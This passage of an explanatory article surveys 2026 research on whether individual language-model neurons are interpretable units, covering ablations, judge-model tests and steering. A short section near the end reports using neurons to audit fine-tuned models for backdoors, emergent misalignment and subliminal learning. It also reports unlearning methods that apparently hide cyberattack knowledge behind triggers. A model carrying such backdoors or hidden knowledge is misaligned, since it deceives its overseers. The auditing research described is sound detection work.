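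Better tools probably also explain part of the rise. Cammarata describes a neuron that did represent the *Titanic*, but his own tool also listed some functions for it that seemed unrelated. The tool looked only at the text before each token, so it missed that the next word in many of those cases was "boat". Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded to "pr", to web addresses in base64 code and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali text also contained words with "pr". Such mistakes make neurons look like worse units of analysis than they are.

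Cammarata warns against relying on a single score, noting that the share depends on how weak an activation one still counts and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations alone. He says that including weak activations mostly adds related things, such as MAGA hats for a neuron about Donald Trump.

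### Can a model do without its weak activations?

A description can reasonably ignore weak activations if they hardly affect the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which appeared at Goodfire on 10 November as a companion to his essay. The model is a mixture of experts, so only some blocks of its neurons run on each token. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations on each run of the model, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

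This result is impressive because the ablation removes all the weak activations together, so it includes their combined effect. But 2.9 per cent may not be small. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that doubling training compute lowers a language model's loss by about 3.4 per cent, so the ablation would undo most of the gain from a doubling. Weak activations could also be essential in rare cases that have little effect on the average. The paper has a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive values in the last row of the SwiGLU table, which suggests that some weak activations matter more for reasoning than for ordinary text.

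Many activations still remain. If 5,000 neurons in a layer are active on a token, 7.8 per cent of them is 390 in that layer alone, whereas a dictionary for the residual stream might use 100 latents.

The group then asked how many different things each neuron does. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They sorted these small circuits, rather than the texts that activate the neuron, into clusters they call modes. Two passages that seem unrelated can belong to one mode if the neuron has the same role in both.

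Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with by far the largest effect on the model, and the rest had only a few modes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic and describe two circuits in which other neurons determine which meaning applies. This is close to what the superposition hypothesis predicts for such neurons, since the later neurons have to separate meanings that the earlier neuron combines.

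A method that sorts circuits into a few clusters might produce tidy modes even for a direction with no meaning, so the researchers included random directions as a baseline. Heap and colleagues' results for random transformers had shown why this check matters.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

In the last part of the study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. In one of several tests by Tigges and colleagues, a judge model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

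That test is easier than it sounds, because random text seldom comes close to a neuron's subject and so doesn't show when a description is too broad. Neurons that are rarely active are also a problem. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 100, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of those passages and 95 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 passages, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so most of its flags are wrong.

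The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron, which raised the model's loss, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a judge predicted from the description. These values lowered the loss by 73 per cent as much as the best possible values would have. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output. But it covers only the strong activations, which the group also found easiest to describe.

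They also used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be difficult with descriptions that only summarised a few familiar examples.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and the two published a pair of posts on 23 November.

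Whatever activates a neuron, it always adds a multiple of the same vector,

$$a\,w$$

where $a$ is its activation and $w$ is its column of the MLP's second matrix. Shone and Dunlap read $w$ with the J-lens, which lists the words that a vector makes the model more likely to produce.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" on a prompt about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and on another about the author of a Gospel (John). Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the vector it adds is a multiple of $-w$. The two prompts have little in common, so anyone who looks only at the neuron's inputs will call it polysemantic. An automatic description based on its inputs doesn't mention John.

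In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron that writes both "cat" and "car" whenever it is active would count as doing this, because each time it adds one, it adds the other as interference. The "John" neuron doesn't count, however many unrelated inputs activate it.

The result depends on the J-lens, which mostly shows concepts that a single word can express. A neuron could add both "John" and something that no single token can express, and the lens would show only "John". The 1 per cent figure may therefore be too low.

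Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing at different depths. They added outputs from one layer at other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This seems to conflict with the drift between layers that led other researchers to build the tuned lens. It fits better with Lawson and colleagues' finding that the same latent appears at very different depths on different tokens, as one would expect if all the layers used much the same set of directions.

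The third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so it would be a mistake to look for the one neuron that stores it. Most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can read the fact from them, but only by considering them together.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on the kind of tasks where latents had given disappointing results. They, or an agent based on Claude, chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and the words in the J-lens.

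The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Latents also tend to do worse than a linear probe at detection. Unlike latents, neurons come with the model, so there is little reason to use compute to train a dictionary if the two do a job equally well.

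Good steering doesn't show that either neurons or latents are the right units. But neurons have one advantage as evidence, because the model itself adds $w$ to the stream whenever the neuron is active, so it certainly uses this vector in normal operation. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts.

They also compared fine-tuned models with their originals, neuron by neuron. They could do this because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is still recognisably the same unit afterwards. They looked for neurons behind backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Researchers can make similar comparisons with latents by running one dictionary on both models, as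 OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-4o, but a dictionary made for the original model may lack latents for what fine-tuning added.

Their other case study was unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge. They examined public models that had supposedly unlearned material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through something like a backdoor, where a trigger changes the model's behavior. That would be useful to know even for someone who doesn't care about units of analysis, because hidden knowledge might come back.

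Interest in neurons has spread beyond these groups. Neuronpedia, a site known for its catalogue of latents, covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models by November, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026).

### Does reading each neuron explain the model?

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

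This disagreement is partly about words. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata would regard a neuron's two or three meanings as a group that the network treats as similar. Anyone using the neuron as a detector would still have to know all of them. A neuron that responds to "diy" and "do it yourself" is easy to handle because its meanings are close. It is harder when the connection is clear only to someone who has studied how the neuron developed in training.

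Nanda also told reporters that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because its role can depend on what else is active. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Even a perfect list of single-neuron descriptions would not cover such combinations. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and frontier models have far more neurons.

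Cammarata, by contrast, expects the connections between neurons to help, because explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. The modes that Tigges and colleagues found are a modest start, because they describe each neuron through its connections. But nobody has yet explained a whole language model this way, so we don't know whether the analogy holds. Nanda's objection that neurons can combine in many ways applies equally to latents, so it is a reason to expect less from any list of units and doesn't favour dictionaries over neurons.

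Another doubt is whether descriptions that fit neurons on ordinary web text also hold on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) congratulates Goodfire on its work but notes that one aim of the field was to predict how models behave in situations nobody expected. The texts that activated neurons beyond their previous maximum are some evidence that the descriptions hold more widely. But the researchers wrote those texts to match the descriptions, and a surprise would come from a text that doesn't match.

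Researchers in the field were calmer than the headlines. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited posts came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while researchers who do, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are understandable, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Shone, Dunlap and Arora's group don't work for Goodfire, and their results also support neurons, so the case doesn't rest on one company. But they studied different questions, and none repeated the audit behind the 90 per cent figure.

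### Superposition in the residual stream

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for tangled neurons. Even if that's right, superposition could still occur in the residual stream, which is narrower than the MLPs and has no nonlinear function of its own.

Neurons can be monosemantic even when the stream between them carries more features than it has dimensions. In a small example, one layer has three neurons, each for a single feature, which write to a two-dimensional stream along directions 120 degrees apart. Three neurons in the next layer read along the same directions and apply ReLU. If only the first neuron is active, at strength 1, the later neurons receive inputs of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the interference by setting the negative inputs to zero, so the later neurons output 1, 0 and 0, and all six neurons are monosemantic.

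Clean neurons may even make superposition in the residual stream more likely. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so if each neuron has a different meaning, the MLP alone writes more directions than can all be at right angles. This argument isn't conclusive, because some of those meanings could be compounds. Neurons for "red circle" and "blue square" might write mixtures of a few directions for colours and shapes, so the stream would need fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

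Clean neurons therefore do little to help someone who has only the vector at one point in the stream. The vector's coordinates cannot replace neurons, since the few unusual coordinates that Elhage and colleagues investigated seem to be a side effect of training. The person still needs a dictionary, a lens or some other way to find directions.

Someone who can watch the whole model run has another option, because the stream is a sum:

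$$x = \text{embedding} + \text{attention outputs} + \sum_i a_i w_i$$

The last term lists what every neuron so far has added. It is exact, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates $x$, but it is long. Halfway through a 50-layer model with 2,000 dimensions in its stream, 200,000 neurons could have contributed. If 7.8 per cent of them matter on a given token, as the ablation in Qwen suggests, the sum has about 15,600 terms. Many of those terms may add to the same concept, as in the earlier example where two layers contributed 40 and 60 per cent of "this text is a contract". A latent can collect them into one number, whereas someone reading a list of neurons has to combine them.

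Attention outputs are a bigger gap in neuron-based analysis. A head passes information through 64 or 128 dimensions without applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate, so it has no neurons, and researchers could rotate those dimensions without changing what the head does. When a name mover head in GPT-2 small copies "Mary" to the end of a sentence, even clean MLP neurons can't provide a unit for describing the information it carries.
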